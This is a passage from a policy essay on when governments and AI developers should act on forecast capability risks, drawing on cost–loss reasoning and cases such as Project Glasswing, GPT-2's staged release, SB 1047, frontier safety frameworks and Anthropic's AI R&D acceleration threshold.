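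The two estimates lead to different decisions only when *C*/*L* is between 1% and 15%. Both assessors would recommend a £100,000 measure that prevented the same loss, and neither would recommend one that cost £4 million. The NCSC's basic advice barely changed as AI improved because patching and strong passwords were already worth their cost at the old level of threat.

The rule is reliable only if *L* is estimated well, and *L* should include only the loss that the measure would prevent. If the new software stopped just a quarter of attacks, *L* would be £5 million and *C*/*L* would rise to 20%, too high for either assessor to justify acting. Similarly, a safeguard on one company's model prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable model without it.

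For an engineered pandemic, *L* could be so large that the rule justifies almost any protection at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full here, because nobody can check whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 0.1%. Governments have limited budgets, so in such cases they can do better by asking which measure prevents the most harm for the money.

### Lead time, reversibility and trust

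The simple rule assumes that protection works as soon as someone pays for it. If protection takes time to work, an official has to choose between starting now and waiting until a test demonstrates the dangerous capability.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the capability will ever arrive, and that once attackers have it, the chance of an attack on the hospitals is 2% a month. Waiting saves the £1 million if the capability never arrives, so the expected saving is £0.5 million. But each month in which attackers have the capability and the hospitals lack protection adds an expected loss of 0.5 × 2% × £20 million, or £0.2 million. Waiting is cheaper only if that unprotected period is shorter than two and a half months.

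The length of the gap in protection depends on how much notice a demonstration gives. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so tests of closed models give defenders about that much notice before open-weight models catch up. Defenders can therefore wait for a demonstration before starting a measure that takes six months. Waiting to start one that takes 18 months, as the American network for detecting nuclear tests did, would leave a gap of roughly a year, and replacing a country's encryption takes even longer.

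Reversible measures are easier to justify. If the hospitals could hire the protection for £250,000 every three months, and would know after the first three months whether they needed it, a false alarm would cost £250,000 instead of £1 million. The probability needed to justify protection would fall from 5% to 1.3%, close to the anchored estimate. Access restrictions can work this way, because a company can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Laws are harder to reverse than company decisions, which is a reason to want better evidence before passing them.

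Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to respond. An official who acts on every 5% risk will, on average, see nothing happen 19 times out of 20, even if the 5% estimates are accurate. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence that false alarms weaken responses in a 2009 study of American tornadoes. Tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, and an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

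The calculation should include the effect of false alarms on later warnings. Suppose that a false alarm makes the next warning 10% less effective, and that an effective warning is worth £2 million, as it is for the hospitals at a 15% risk. Each false alarm then costs an extra £200,000, and the probability needed to justify protection rises from 5% to almost 6%. The increase is small, but the loss grows if people stop listening altogether. Giving a probability with each warning may help, since people who are told there is a one in ten chance have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

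### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A recent example of acting late is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on 7 April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source projects access to the Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects and tracks them in a public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figures for early September, and a later review by the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives those for early November.

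| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months, maintainers received about 2,800 more reports, and the ledger recorded 15 more fixes. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but someone still had to check each report, write a fix that broke nothing else and persuade users to install it. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, says that most people who do this work for open-source software are unpaid volunteers.

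Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counted duplicates and withdrawn findings.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, defends the project by arguing that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products. The ledger probably misses some open-source fixes too. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed, and maintainers usually publish a vulnerability once they have a patch. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. The backlog is therefore good evidence that software remained exposed, but not yet that anyone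 was harmed as a result.

More vulnerabilities might have been fixed if preparation had started earlier. In May 2025, eleven months before Glasswing began, the NCSC predicted that AI-assisted vulnerability research would be important. Governments and software companies could have used that time to pay maintainers and build tools for checking reports, without seeing Mythos first.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used such tools to reduce thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. This removes much of the work of sorting reports, though maintainers still have to release the fixes. Nobody knows how much smaller Glasswing's backlog would have been with earlier spending.

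### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

For nine months, only a few partner organisations outside OpenAI could study the full GPT-2 model. The restriction probably gave little protection after the first six months, because in August two computer science graduates published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The damage to trust outlasted the restriction, and Casado was still citing GPT-2 as a false alarm five years later.

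In its defence, OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It wanted AI researchers to practise withholding a model before they had one that was clearly dangerous. During the delay, outside partners studied whether readers believed the model's text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Withholding the model sacrificed little and was easy to reverse, so the cost–loss rule could justify it even if the probability of harm was low. OpenAI would have made a stronger case to the public if it had stated that probability.

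### The objections to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have been harder to reverse. It would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or cyber attacks causing at least $500 million of damage.

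Opponents said that legislators were acting on speculation. In a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Other critics feared that the threat of liability might stop companies from releasing open-weight models that universities and small firms depend on, because a developer cannot control what people do with a model after they download it.

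Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but his main complaint was that the bill would have applied strict rules to the most basic uses of a large model while exempting small models used in risky settings. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security. His argument was partly supported four months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled leading American models at a training cost far below the bill's threshold.

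Newsom did not argue in his veto that only demonstrated capabilities should count. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked for trend data in the form of an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

The bill's supporters, led by Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it mostly required large companies to do the testing they had already promised. Legislators had also narrowed it in August 2024, so that the state could generally seek penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, and the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. Nobody can determine how much harm the bill would have done, because it never took effect. The veto appears to have done little harm so far. Nobody has publicly linked the missing rules to a disaster between the veto and January 2026, when the bill's successor, SB 53, came into force.

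### Who loses access

Restricting a model also affects people who would have used it for defence. When the US government asked Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, anyone relying on those models to find flaws in their own software risked losing access to them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, calls the request an order and dates it to 12 June. It objects to how the government acted, arguing that a well-designed pause applies before release and follows a rule the company has already accepted. The suspension came after release, at officials' discretion, so customers could not have planned for it.

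Companies also restrict themselves. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers hold back a model when something looks wrong.

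Supporters of restricted access say that the model would also help attackers, and that selected organisations can use it to fix their software first. That is a good reason for a short delay, but it mainly benefits those organisations. A volunteer maintainer or a small hospital benefits only if others find the flaws, write the patches and deliver them before open-weight models catch up. Judging by Glasswing's ledger, that process often takes longer than four to seven months.

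### If-then commitments

Governments and companies can prepare for a dangerous AI capability now and wait for evidence before acting. In an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance how it will respond to the capability, then does so when evidence shows that it has arrived or is close. People can agree on the response even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. If the concern turns out to be a false alarm, the company has wasted only the effort it spent preparing.

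Many AI companies have published policies of this kind (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Ideally, each policy pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection, and the company stops development or release if it cannot meet the standard in time. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

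Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An if-then commitment binds a company to very little when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

A clear commitment can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's safety policy used to imply that the company would pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Announcing that a model had reached a threshold could therefore lead to a very costly pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to announce it. The company dropped the implied pause in February 2026, arguing mainly that less careful competitors would take the lead if it stopped alone.

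Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They came to see it more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an exception for cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. They now think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it will not honour. That is reasonable, but it makes the "then" part of the if-then commitment much weaker.

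### Safety margins

A company can start its response before a model reaches the dangerous level. The right margin depends on how fast capability grows, how often the company tests and how long the safeguards take. If capability doubles every *d* months, tests come every *i* months and safeguards take *T* months, capability can grow by this factor before the safeguards are ready:

2^((*i* + *T*)/*d*)

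If a company tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, it should allow for nine months of progress. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the length of tasks a model can do grows by a factor of 2^(9/4.7), or 3.8, in that time. If the danger begins with tasks that take an expert eight hours, the company should start building safeguards when a model can do tasks of about two hours.

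Anchoring to present capabilities gives a factor of 1, which is no margin. The size of a margin therefore depends on a trend forecast, even in a policy triggered by a demonstrated capability. If the trend speeds up, the margin may be too small. Even on a cautious reading, the length of the longest cyber tasks that AI models could complete grew about tenfold in the seven months to April 2026, which would have exceeded a margin of 3.8.

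A wider margin causes more false alarms, because some models will reach the early trigger and never become dangerous. Companies can limit the burden of false alarms by preparing the safeguards at the first trigger and imposing them on users only at a second one.

### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

Two sets of rules now turn companies' safety policies into legal documents, but they treat expected capabilities differently. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving their safety policies to the EU's AI Office.

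The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires each company to estimate when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin for possible errors in its tests and for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment. An assessment confined to demonstrated capabilities would not meet these requirements.

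California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do to reduce the risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so a company can hardly ignore what it expects a model to do. But it does not have to publish a date or a probability for future capabilities.

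SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines may encourage companies to write vague policies, since a precise promise is easier to break. A forecast carries less of this risk if the law only requires companies to make and explain it, not to be right.

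### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on what it expected, that it had met a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. The threshold does not concern misuse, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) points out that a faster pace would make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. If the AI time horizon's doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, the horizon would grow more than a hundredfold over two years instead of about elevenfold.

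The policy's threshold can be met in two ways. AI models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice its earlier rate, with AI's help plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a year's progress used to equal a ninefold increase in computing power, it would now have to equal an 81-fold increase.

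The public version of the company's August risk report said that AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

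In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked a large speed-up that might come before full automation.

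METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main study covered evidence up to late October, concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The team attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

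Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

The declaration came on 10 November, in the documents for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the text. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about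 a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress.

The words "or expect" allow for a delay, because the research behind faster progress is already months old by the time benchmark scores show it. The cost–loss rule gives another reason to include them. A company that waits for its central estimate to reach two acts only when there is about an even chance that the true figure is higher. That is the right time to act only if the response costs about half as much as the loss it prevents. Anthropic's planned responses include logging all critical AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of its risk reports. If these would prevent even a small chance of a catastrophe, they are probably worth starting much earlier. The policy itself suggests that adding lower thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

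Declaring the threshold met probably also became easier once doing so no longer implied a pause. Anthropic paused general releases only three weeks later, and its policy did not require it to.

A threshold based on expectation is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers speed up. The declaration also gives no figure for the expected acceleration, no date and no indication of which models the company has in mind. Without those details, outsiders will not be able to tell later whether the forecast was right.
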